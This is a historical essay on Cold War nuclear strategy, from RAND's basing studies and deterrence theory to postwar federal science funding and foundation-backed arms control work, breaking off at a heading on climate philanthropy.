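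Before 1945, generals based their views on strategy largely on wars that they or their predecessors had fought. Scientists built weapons for the Second World War but rarely took part in making strategy, according to Friedman's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* (1963). Some improved tactics by studying combat records, a practice known as operational research. In 1941 British aircraft were damaging few German submarines because crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, the depth a submarine could reach in the average warning time. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that crews could no longer locate a submarine that deep, so only those caught near the surface were worth attacking. They recommended a setting of 25 feet. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (1983), the results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British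 had a new explosive.

There were no records of a war between two nuclear powers, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could not show how one would go. Both officers and civilians therefore had to reason from assumptions, and many civilians had more training in that.

Bernard Brodie, a naval historian at Yale, drew the main conclusion early, in *The Absolute Weapon*, a 1946 book that he edited. He argued that no defence could stop every bomber and that a single bomb could ruin a city, so a country with three times as many bombs as its enemy would gain little if the enemy had enough to destroy its cities. Armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, Brodie wrote, but from now on their "chief purpose must be to avert them". He said the first task for the United States was to make sure it could retaliate after an attack, but he did not work out how many of its bombers would survive one.

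### A think tank for the Air Force

Before the war ended, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, told his senior officers, all of them pilots, that they could no longer run the service with pilots alone. He gave $10 million of leftover research money to the Douglas Aircraft Company to keep civilian scientists working on future warfare. Project RAND, short for research and development, began in 1946. Its privileged access to the Air Force soon made it harder for Douglas to bid for aircraft contracts, so in May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit organisation, with a loan from the Ford Foundation.

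According to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, the mathematician John Williams persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who supervised RAND for the Air Force, to let him hire economists and political scientists. Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997) found no direct evidence for this popular story, and the records suggest that the relevant section included social scientists from the start. In early 1949, economics and social science together received 17% of RAND's research budget, compared with 29% for missiles.

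RAND's main method was systems analysis. Operational research was the study of how best to use existing weapons, while systems analysis compared whole future systems, including aircraft, bases, fuel and crews, by what each would cost to achieve a stated aim. In the first large attempt, a team under Edwin Paxson compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union per dollar. The team's answer was a mass of cheap, old-fashioned bombers. Hounshell calls the study a debacle, because it ignored how little bomb material the United States had and assumed a campaign of a single strike. Air Force pilots, who wanted a much better aircraft, hated it. After a second broad study also failed, RAND gave up on a complete science of air war and turned to narrower questions.

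In December 1951 Brodie, who had joined RAND, and three colleagues began a grim study of what the hydrogen bomb would do, almost a year before the United States tested one. They drew circles of damage to scale and laid them over maps. They estimated that 55 of the largest bombs would destroy the 50 biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people, and that an attack on industry designed to spare civilians would still kill about 10 million. Jim Lipp, a missile engineer, dropped out after three weeks. Brodie decided that an exchange of such weapons would be national suicide and suggested using them against Soviet armies instead of cities. He later changed his mind twice about using them on the battlefield.

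### Second-strike capability

In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND about overseas bases, and the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter took on the question. The plan for 1956 was to keep about 1,600 medium bombers at 30 bases in the United States and send them to about 70 bases abroad when war began. Being close to Soviet targets saved fuel and aircraft but made the bombers easier to attack. Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, estimated that a surprise raid with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75–85% of the medium bombers at their American bases. If crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss would fall below 20%. Most of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea and were likely to get too little warning.

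The four analysts recommended keeping the bombers at home and landing them at foreign bases near enemy territory only to refuel, for two or three hours at a time. Refuelling entirely in the air would also have kept the bombers away from exposed bases, but the campaign would have cost more than three times as much.

The reasoning depends on second-strike capability, which means being able to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack:

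bombers that reach their targets = bombers owned × share that survives the attack × share that gets through enemy defences

Suppose a country has 100 bombers parked in the open, and a surprise attack leaves 10. If half of those get through, five reach their targets. If the country protects its bombers so that 60 survive, 30 reach their targets at the same rate, even though it had the same number of aircraft before the war.

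Protecting bombers works better than buying more of them. If a tenth of an exposed force survives an attack, only 20 of 200 exposed bombers would survive and ten would reach their targets. Even if protection adds 30% to the price of each bomber, the budget for 100 exposed bombers buys 77 protected ones, of which 46 survive and 23 reach their targets. The 1954 study contains a similar calculation for bases abroad. Better defences there would raise the cost of each bomber by 30% but cut the cost of each surviving one by 35%, which implies that the share surviving would double.

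Wohlstetter brought the argument to a wider public in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. The longer version, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), attacked the comforting belief that nuclear weapons on both sides automatically prevent war. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that any one of those bombers would survive on the ground at about one in a million, even in a strong shelter. If the Soviet Union aimed 1,000 missiles at each bomber, that figure would require each missile to have only about a 1.4% chance of destroying its target.

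Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, have the fuel to reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences and destroy its targets despite shelters. Strength at one hurdle does not make up for failure at another. Submarines, for example, are easy to hide, but they are still useless for retaliation if the order doesn't reach them, and getting it to them is hard.

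### Bargaining with an enemy, and surviving a war

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked at RAND and Harvard, treated conflict as a form of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies who both want to avoid a nuclear war have a common interest. A threat can fail if carrying it out would also ruin the country that made it, because the enemy may not believe it, so Schelling looked at ways to make threats believable. One is to give up the option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Another is to take a step that raises the risk of a war neither side fully controls.

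Schelling also showed how fear alone could start a war. In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Two countries with exposed bombers face the same problem, since whichever strikes first can destroy the other's force. Schelling concluded that the United States was safer if Soviet weapons could also survive an attack, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to hurry. Few officers would have learned this from experience, because their job had always been to destroy the enemy's weapons. His reasoning became a central argument for arms control, including the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists.

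Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, focused on what would happen if deterrence failed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he tabulated possible outcomes, from two million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought a government should care about the difference between 20 million deaths and 100 million, and that civil defence could help decide which occurred. The mathematician James Newman called the book a moral tract on mass murder. Kahn could fairly reply that refusing to compare terrible outcomes does nothing to prevent the worst of them. But nobody could know how long an economy would take to recover from losing 20 million people and its largest cities within a few days.

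### False precision

Critics most often objected that the strategists gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. Blackett, who had helped found operational research, argued in 1961 that the new strategists built elaborate calculations on doubtful assumptions. He had been able to check his advice on depth charges against the next month's results, but nobody could check a nuclear war plan that way.

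Small disagreements about each step also become large when analysts multiply the probabilities. A force meets five of Wohlstetter's hurdles after war begins, and a well-informed officer could find either 90% or 70% a reasonable estimate of a bomber's chance at each. An analyst who uses 90% expects 59 of every 100 bombers to succeed, while one who uses 70% expects 17.

Wohlstetter wrote that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957, and that analysts had been most hopeful about the weapons they knew least about. He also warned that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical points in the 1960s. The logic of the second strike was sound, but this forecast was too alarming. It depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the feared missile gap turned out not to exist.

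Secrecy made such errors harder to catch. In 1956 Blackett thought it unlikely that a hydrogen bomb could fit on a long-range missile. Wohlstetter correctly pointed out that secret information had already proved Blackett wrong, but the same secrecy meant that outsiders could seldom check the insiders' figures.

The basing study was easier to defend against the charge than most. Its four analysts varied the number and size of Soviet bombs and found that the case for refuelling bases held throughout, while the performance of overseas operating bases depended heavily on the assumptions. A comparison that holds under very different guesses can be useful even if each number in it is wrong. The study did not stay useful for long, though. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against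 intercontinental missiles.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

By the late 1950s the field had spread well beyond RAND. The other armed services set up or hired similar organisations, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. In 1958 Harvard opened its Center for International Affairs, where Schelling taught, and the Institute for Strategic Studies began work in London. Kahn left RAND in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute. Civilians could now make a career of nuclear strategy, moving between universities, institutes and government.

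Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, brought many RAND analysts to Washington. Charles Hitch, RAND's chief economist, took charge of the Pentagon's budget, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, led its systems analysts. Enthoven, then about 30, reportedly told a sceptical general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

Hitch introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had each received a share of the budget and divided it largely as they liked. PPBS grouped spending by purpose, so Air Force bombers, Air Force missiles and Navy submarines that could all destroy the same Soviet targets competed for the same money. Analysts compared what it would cost over several years to do the job with each.

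These comparisons affected decisions. McNamara stopped the Air Force from putting its B-70 bomber into production and cancelled Skybolt, a missile designed for bombers to carry. He limited the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, far fewer than the Air Force wanted, though some of President Kennedy's advisers thought half as many would be enough. Politics probably influenced the number as much as analysis did.

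Officers learned the method too. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year comparing every programme that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters, according to his *Thinking About America's Defense*. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack for less than the defence would cost. The study helped move policy towards a secure second strike and weakened the case for the shelter programme, which Congress was already neglecting. McNamara soon said that the United States could absorb a surprise attack and still launch a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system", as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964).

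McNamara's analysts then tried to decide how much retaliation was enough. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith later published the figures. Bombs equivalent to 400 megatons would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry, and twice that would destroy about 77%. The calculation showed where extra bombs stopped adding much damage, but the analysts had no way to measure how much damage would deter a Soviet leader.

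### One budget method for every department

In August 1965 President Johnson told his cabinet to introduce PPBS across the civilian government. Departments had to define their purposes, group their spending under them, write multi-year plans and study the alternatives. They had few trained analysts and only months to begin.

The method suited some questions. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared ways of preventing early deaths and estimated that encouraging people to wear seat belts would cost less than $100 per death averted, and a programme against colorectal cancer more than $40,000. These figures were rough, but the gap was so wide that large errors would not have changed the ranking. The State Department had no comparable way to measure how much an embassy in one country added to peace compared with an aid programme in another.

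Congress also continued to vote money by agency and by traditional categories, so budget officials still prepared the old documents and based their decisions on them, and the new plans became extra paperwork. President Nixon's budget office stopped requiring the plans in June 1971. The political scientist Allen Schick, who wrote the best-known account of the failure, concluded that PPBS had never become part of how departments routinely prepared their budgets.

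The Pentagon had spent a decade learning from RAND before it adopted the system, and McNamara used the results himself. Most other departments received the forms but had neither that experience nor a head who wanted the results. RAND had made a similar mistake when it first tried to develop a general science of air war, and had done better once it chose narrower problems. Some of the analysts' offices, and the demand for people to staff them, outlasted the requirement. RAND opened a graduate school in 1970, one of the first eight programmes in public policy analysis, according to RAND's *Our History*.

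### Did the strategists change policy?

Historians disagree about how much the strategists' work affected what the United States would have done in a war. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) argues that a small group of thinkers, most of them connected with RAND, had a large influence. In his account, they invented the ideas governments used to understand the bomb and then carried those ideas into office. Bruce Kuklick's *Blind Oracles* (2006) argues instead that politicians made decisions for political reasons and that the strategists' theories mostly helped them justify those decisions, often afterwards. Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, expects history to remember RAND as "a handmaiden of the government".

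In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), David Rosenberg showed that the war plans of the 1950s grew out of military routines. Officers found more targets, asked for more bombs, and then used the larger stockpile to cover more targets. The first combined plan for all American nuclear forces, finished in December 1960, would have sent more than 3,000 weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe if there was time to prepare the whole force. It made almost no use of Brodie's idea of holding weapons back to bargain with.

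The basing study is the best case for the strategists' influence on policy, and even that is uncertain. *America's Think Tank* (2008), a review of a book about RAND, credits the study with making deterrence "far more robust". The Air Force did bring many bombers home in the early 1950s. But Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in 1954 that the Air Force was already moving towards the system they preferred, and attributed the change to the growing Soviet stockpile. RAND's advice may also have contributed, since it had finished the first phase of the study in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and several commands on it. We therefore cannot tell from the published report whether RAND persuaded the Air Force. Hounshell adds that histories of RAND focus so heavily on this one project that they are like a description of an elephant based only on its tail.

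LeMay, who commanded the bombers, also had a different solution to their vulnerability. Kaplan reports that in 1957 LeMay told Robert Sprague, who was advising President Eisenhower, that he would destroy the Soviet bombers before they left the ground. Because he planned to strike first, he had much less need of a second-strike capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's response to Wohlstetter's article, agreed with him about surviving an attack but called for American strength to be "overwhelming — not marginal", although he had argued that numbers alone would not make the force safe.

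The strategists had more influence on what the United States bought and how its leaders talked about war than on its plans for fighting one. Kuklick's argument fits the 1950s better than the McNamara years, when former RAND economists could block a bomber programme. In 1961 and 1962 some of them helped write new instructions for the war plan so that a president could choose to spare Soviet cities at first, but military staffs still selected the targets. In 1974 James Schlesinger, a former RAND strategist and by then defence secretary, was still pressing those staffs to prepare smaller attacks, because all the existing options used very large numbers of weapons.

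## How did the nuclear age reorganise science?

Nuclear strategy was a new but small profession. The bomb, and the war that produced it, also changed much older fields such as physics and medicine, mainly by making the federal government their largest funder. Before 1940 the government paid for little research outside agriculture. Foundations, above all Rockefeller and Carnegie, and private companies funded most academic research, and many professors feared that public money would bring political control.

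### The wartime research office

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to let a committee of civilian scientists commission research on weapons. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how it worked. Bush's staff signed contracts with universities and companies instead of hiring scientists into government laboratories. Each contract set a problem and a deadline for a final report but left the method to the researchers. The office also paid overheads, and companies could usually patent their inventions if they let the government use them free of charge for defence. By October 1941 the office's projects had involved 78% of the country's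 leading physicists.

The office's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third, and it spent $536 million in all. Its two largest divisions worked on radar and rockets. It placed about 100 contracts for research on atomic fission before the Army took over that work in 1943. The Army's Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, nearly four times the office's total, mostly for plants to produce uranium and plutonium for bombs.

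### Who paid after the war

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush gave President Truman *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that Roosevelt had requested the year before. Bush warned that a country that relied on others for basic knowledge would fall behind in industry and trade (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). He proposed a single National Research Foundation for medicine, natural science and long-term military research, with a budget of $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth. According to Carnegie Science, the foundation would fund universities and private laboratories strictly on scientific merit, without military or political interference.

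Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, also wanted a foundation, but one that would spread funds across the country, direct research at social problems and keep the resulting patents in public hands. Bush's wartime office had favoured large companies and a few elite universities, and ten states had received 90% of its money. President Truman insisted on appointing the director himself. The argument lasted five years, until Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950.

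By then other agencies had taken over many of the wartime contracts. The Navy opened its Office of Naval Research in 1946 and at first paid for most university work in nuclear physics. The National Institutes of Health took on medical contracts, and their budget grew from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had put under civilian control, inherited the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories and about 38,000 contractor employees. It turned several of the sites into national laboratories, including Argonne near Chicago and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It also added Brookhaven on Long Island, where university scientists could use reactors and particle accelerators that no campus could afford. By the mid-1950s it dominated funding for high-energy physics. The new science foundation began with $225,000 and did not reach the sum Bush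 had wanted for its fifth year until after the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Congress in 1957.

Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, puts federal spending on research and development at about $1 billion a year by the late 1940s, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, and says the Korean War raised it permanently. The Defense Department accounted for roughly four-fifths of the federal total through the 1950s, though it spent most of this on developing weapons. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports that the department also paid for a third of the research and development that American industry did in that decade.

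Academic physics depended almost completely on military funding. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, puts the military share of its research funds at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Such counts usually include the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that mainly made nuclear weapons, so they overstate how much came from the armed forces.

### What wartime contracts did for local invention

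Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, tested whether the wartime money had lasting effects. They matched 3,137 patented inventions that Bush's office or the Manhattan Project had funded to the full record of American patents. They then compared clusters, meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the government effort had funded, and estimated

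ln(patents(i,c,t)) = β(t) × ln(share(i,c)) + α(i,c) + δ(t) + ε(i,c,t)

where i is a county, c a technology and t a year. The terms α and δ do the same job as μ and θ in the equation for climate and conflict, removing lasting differences between clusters and changes that affected all of them at once. β(t) therefore measures how far the heavily funded clusters had pulled ahead by year t.

Before 1940, heavily and lightly funded clusters grew at the same rate. Patenting in the heavily funded ones jumped during the war, fell back when it ended and then rose steadily. A cluster where the government funded 20% of wartime patents produced about 20% more patents a year by 1960, and 30% more by 1970, than one where it funded 10%. In Middlesex, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to their old level, and were more than ten times that level by 1965.

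Gross and Sampat conclude that the clusters grew because the wartime projects left behind a local pool of skilled people, firms and laboratories, which attracted others. The wartime contractors account for little of this growth, and so do patents that cite wartime inventions. Later government spending does not explain it either, since clusters with little post-war federal funding grew similarly. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university.

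Counties in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s account for all of the gains, which supports Kilgore's warning about concentration. The comparison also measures the gap between places, so some heavily funded clusters may have gained inventors at the expense of others. To see whether the whole country benefited, the two economists compared American patents with British and French ones. In the most heavily funded technologies, patenting rose over 50% more in America than in Britain and France. But Britain had been bombed and France occupied, so American research money may not explain the whole difference.

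### How much was due to the bomb?

Only 388 of the 3,137 inventions, about 12%, came from the Manhattan Project, and the lasting effect on patents was mainly in electronics, where radar mattered most. Patents understate the bomb's contribution, because the 1946 atomic energy law barred private patents on weapons and much of the work stayed secret. Even so, the regional boom would probably have happened without the bomb. The table roughly divides the other changes.

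| Change | Where it began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research contracts with universities | Bush's committee in 1940, before anyone knew a bomb was feasible | The war |
| Large federal budgets for medical research | Wartime work on penicillin, malaria and wounds | The war |
| National laboratories for nuclear and particle physics | Manhattan Project sites | The bomb |
| Cheap radioactive materials for research | Reactors built for the bomb project | The bomb |
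| Military money as the mainstay of peacetime physics | Radar, missiles and nuclear weapons | Both, and the Cold War that followed |

The bomb also made it easier for the government to keep funding science. After the First World War, most American scientists had returned to their earlier sources of funding. After 1945, officials believed that the next war might be decided within days, by weapons that scientists had to develop beforehand.

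### Effects on biology, ecology and climate science

The Atomic Energy Commission's reactors could make radioactive isotopes, forms of ordinary elements that give off radiation, which lets researchers trace them through a body or a chemical reaction. Before the war, a few laboratories had made small quantities in particle accelerators. The historian Angela Creager reports in *Life Atomic* (2013) that the commission had sent out nearly 64,000 shipments of radioactive materials by 1955. Biochemists fed plants carbon-14 to trace the steps of photosynthesis, and doctors used radioactive iodine to examine and treat the thyroid gland. Creager argues that the commission also wanted isotopes to show the public that atomic energy had a peaceful side. That message became harder to sustain later in the 1950s, as fear of fallout grew.

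Ecologists gained funding and a way to trace materials through ecosystems. In 1954 the commission paid the brothers Eugene and Howard Odum to study a coral reef at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll where the United States tested bombs. They measured how much food the reef's plants made and how much its inhabitants consumed, and found the two roughly in balance. Ecologists at Oak Ridge and other weapons sites followed radioactive waste through soil, insects and fish, which helped make the study of how energy and nutrients move through an ecosystem a quantitative science.

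Fallout also helped scientists study the atmosphere. In *Entangled Histories* (2012), the historian Paul Edwards describes how the networks that tracked bomb debris showed scientists how air circulates at high altitudes and between hemispheres. Nuclear tests had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's air by 1963. After most testing moved underground, the level fell as plants and oceans took up the carbon, and researchers used the decline to estimate how quickly carbon dioxide moves between air, land and sea. Weapons designers and weather forecasters needed similar calculations of how fluids move, and both were early users of electronic computers. Los Alamos and Livermore later developed climate models.

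Nuclear programmes were only one source of climate science. Weather forecasting and aviation had also given governments reasons to measure the upper air, and the continuous record of carbon dioxide that Charles Keeling began in 1958 was unrelated to fallout.

### Did military money distort physics?

The historian Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article that military demand had drawn physicists towards devices and techniques and away from a deeper understanding of nature. He wrote that physicists who took military money for basic research had only "the illusion of autonomy". His main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser.

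Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, disagreed. In *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Wang writes that Kevles saw a more diverse discipline, in which most physicists welcomed their part in national security. Particle physics flourished under the same patrons as microelectronics.

Their disagreement is partly about the baseline, as it is in disputes over additional climate finance. To call physics distorted, one has to know how it would have developed under other patrons, who would also have had aims. In the 1930s, for example, the Rockefeller Foundation steered biology towards the methods of physics and chemistry. Without military money there would also have been far fewer physicists to do any kind of work.

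Stanford's two-mile particle accelerator gives each side some support. Stanford physicists asked the government for $78 million in April 1957 and, according to Wang, offered little justification beyond the machine's value to high-energy physics. The Atomic Energy Commission justified its spending on such machines to Congress as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower endorsed the project in 1959 and asked Congress for $100 million. The physicists got the instrument they wanted, which had no obvious military use, but they got it because of a rivalry they did not control.

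There is better evidence that patrons influenced the choice of subjects. Physics Today cites research by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who traces nonlinear optics to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The lasting shift of American patents towards electronics also fits Forman's view, though it concerns inventions rather than basic physics.

Patrons had less control over the answers. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) describe a military-funded project whose researchers interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Forman's strongest remaining point is that some research was never done because no agency would pay for it, and historians can't easily count that research.

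### Secrecy and the Oppenheimer hearing

Nuclear money came with rules that most scientists had never worked under in peacetime. The 1946 law made information about the design and production of atomic weapons secret from the start, even if the person who discovered it had no government connection. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes a group of young university scientists who tried and failed, soon after the war, to publish an explanation of how the bomb worked. They wanted to prove that secrecy was futile, since any competent physicist could deduce how it worked.

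Scientists needed a security clearance for secret work. A reviewer in Inference recalls that even a young physicist going to Los Alamos for a summer job had to get one. The checks also spread to open research. In 1949, after newspapers reported that a communist held one of the Atomic Energy Commission's student fellowships, Congress required the FBI to investigate every fellow, including those whose work involved no secrets.

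Theoretical physicists attracted the most suspicion. Kaiser (2007), in *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all connected to J. Robert Oppenheimer. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

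A three-member board heard the case over about four weeks in the spring of 1954. It agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners upheld the decision by four to one. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could still do physics, but he could no longer see the secret information he needed to advise the government on nuclear weapons. Officials had silenced a critic inside the system without having to answer his argument. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

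## What did philanthropy build in nuclear security and climate?

In the decades after the Oppenheimer hearing, private foundations funded nuclear experts who were not paid by the government. A different group of foundations later tried to organise a much larger effort on climate.

### How to tell whether field-building worked

Field-building means funding people, centres, journals and networks so that a subject gains a lasting body of experts. *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide by Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises foundations, defines a field as a community of people and organisations working towards a common goal with common approaches. It lists the marks of a strong field as a shared identity, agreed methods, sound research, strong leadership, public support, reliable funding and favourable policies, but notes that some fields, such as conflict resolution, succeed without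 broad public support.

A field can improve on these measures while the problem stays the same. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Heising-Simons Foundation spent about $107 million on mathematics for young children between 2011 and 2023. Leading early childhood journals published 50 articles on the subject in the five years before 2012 and 304 between 2018 and 2022. Over the same decade, the mathematics scores of American nine- and ten-year-olds stayed flat or fell.

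Nothmann and colleagues, who also write for Bridgespan, advise funders to claim credit for contributing to a change, not for causing it. They also recommend assessing a field before making the first grant, because few people can accurately describe what it was like ten years earlier. The advice is sensible, but a funder who claims only a contribution can hardly ever fail. A more demanding test is whether someone in power made a different decision because the field existed.

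### Ford and the arms control centres

The Ford Foundation's first contribution to nuclear expertise was the loan that helped RAND leave the Douglas Aircraft Company in 1948. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* puts the loan and a bank guarantee together at $1 million, while the Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* gives that figure for the loan alone. Ford enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND could study a wider range of subjects. The Air Force remained RAND's main client, so the loan made RAND's analysts more independent of Douglas than of the Air Force.

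Another private donor, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, paid for the meeting that began contact with Soviet experts. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash meetings became regular, and in 1962 participants suggested using sealed automatic earthquake detectors to get around the dispute over test ban inspections. The American and Soviet governments discussed the idea but still did not agree on how many inspections to allow.

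McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had opposed informal contacts of this kind, but he funded them as president of the Ford Foundation from 1966 to 1979. He and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that nobody would replace the arms control experts of the Second World War generation. In 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control, and Bundy bypassed the usual procedures to spend it quickly. Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000, and Ford also supported centres at MIT and Stanford. Harvard's centre trained more than 400 research fellows over the next 25 years.

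The people in these centres disagreed about the purpose of arms control, and Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* (1977) begins by describing the range of opinion. Some people thought weapons evil in themselves and grudgingly accepted limits as a compromise on the way to disarmament. Others hoped arms control would lead to a global system of law. The centres gave both groups fellowships and careers.

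Ford also tried to make the centres permanent. In 1978 it gave Cornell $500,000 for an endowment, on condition that the university add $250,000 and make yearly payments that would grow over time. Cornell never made the yearly payments, and in 1983 one of its vice-presidents warned that the university might be breaking its commitments to Ford. The programme survived, but by then Ford had lost interest in enforcing the terms.

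Two other foundations became major funders in the 1980s. Carnegie Corporation of New York began a nuclear security programme in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation followed a year later. Ruth Adams, who had attended the first Pugwash meeting, directed MacArthur's programme for seven years and gave $133 million to 655 recipients.

### How the field reached Congress

The field's clearest effect on a decision came in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Carnegie Corporation's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) describes a task force on proliferation that the corporation funded through the Brookings Institution. Its members contributed to *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Harvard study of how control over Soviet weapons could fail if republics seceded or civil order collapsed.

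Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had already tried that autumn to get money to help secure the weapons. According to *Traits of contributors to a significant policy*, some senators told him that they could not defend such a vote in a one-minute sound bite. He then joined with Richard Lugar, a Republican who also already attended the Carnegie group's meetings. Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought the two senators together with Ashton Carter, the study's principal author. That November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for their bill, which let the Pentagon spend part of its budget on helping to dismantle and secure Soviet weapons.

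Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* separates the introduction that Hamburg arranged from the effect of more than a decade of earlier grants, which trained the people involved and is much harder to trace. A coup attempt against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had alarmed Washington that August, so Congress might have acted without the foundations, though probably later and with a less developed plan. The Commonwealth Club, a public forum in San Francisco, notes that Carter and the Stanford professor William Perry, who led the work on the idea, both later became defence secretary. The field therefore supplied both the policy and some of the officials who carried it out.

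In the mid-1990s, the Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* argued that the Nunn-Lugar programme had achieved relatively little and become a Pentagon bureaucracy. Georgia Tech later credited the programme with helping to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Russia would have retired some of these anyway under arms control treaties, but Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all of theirs by the end of 1996.

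### MacArthur leaves

Ford turned to other subjects after the Cold War, and the field came to depend heavily on the funders that stayed. MacArthur gave about $460 million over three decades, then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020 under a policy of large, time-limited "big bets". Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* explains that each bet faced a midpoint review. The nuclear programme's review found that the numbers of weapons and nuclear-armed countries had barely changed since 2015, and that international controls had become considerably weaker. MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, announced this early in 2021 and spent a final $30 million.

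Five years was a short time for such a test. Carnegie's grants took eight years to contribute to Nunn–Lugar, and it took the collapse of the Soviet Union to make senators listen. The review also held a few research groups responsible for the behaviour of nine governments.

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. She still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", since MacArthur's grants had been large, flexible and spread over several years. Toma had worked for an association of peace and security funders and was urging donors to step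 in.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives some support to her prediction. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money, but most doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had just spent $5.5 million to bring in such newcomers. The evidence comes from interviews with 68 people, and the evaluators did not report how many people left.

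The evaluators used Bridgespan's framework to score the field, rating its knowledge base as strong and its shared identity as weak. They noted that the same people had led it for decades without building public support. Toma's examples of the field's recent successes suggest why that matters. She listed the nuclear security summits, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia. The summits ended in 2016, the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and New START expired in February 2026.

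### One plan for the climate

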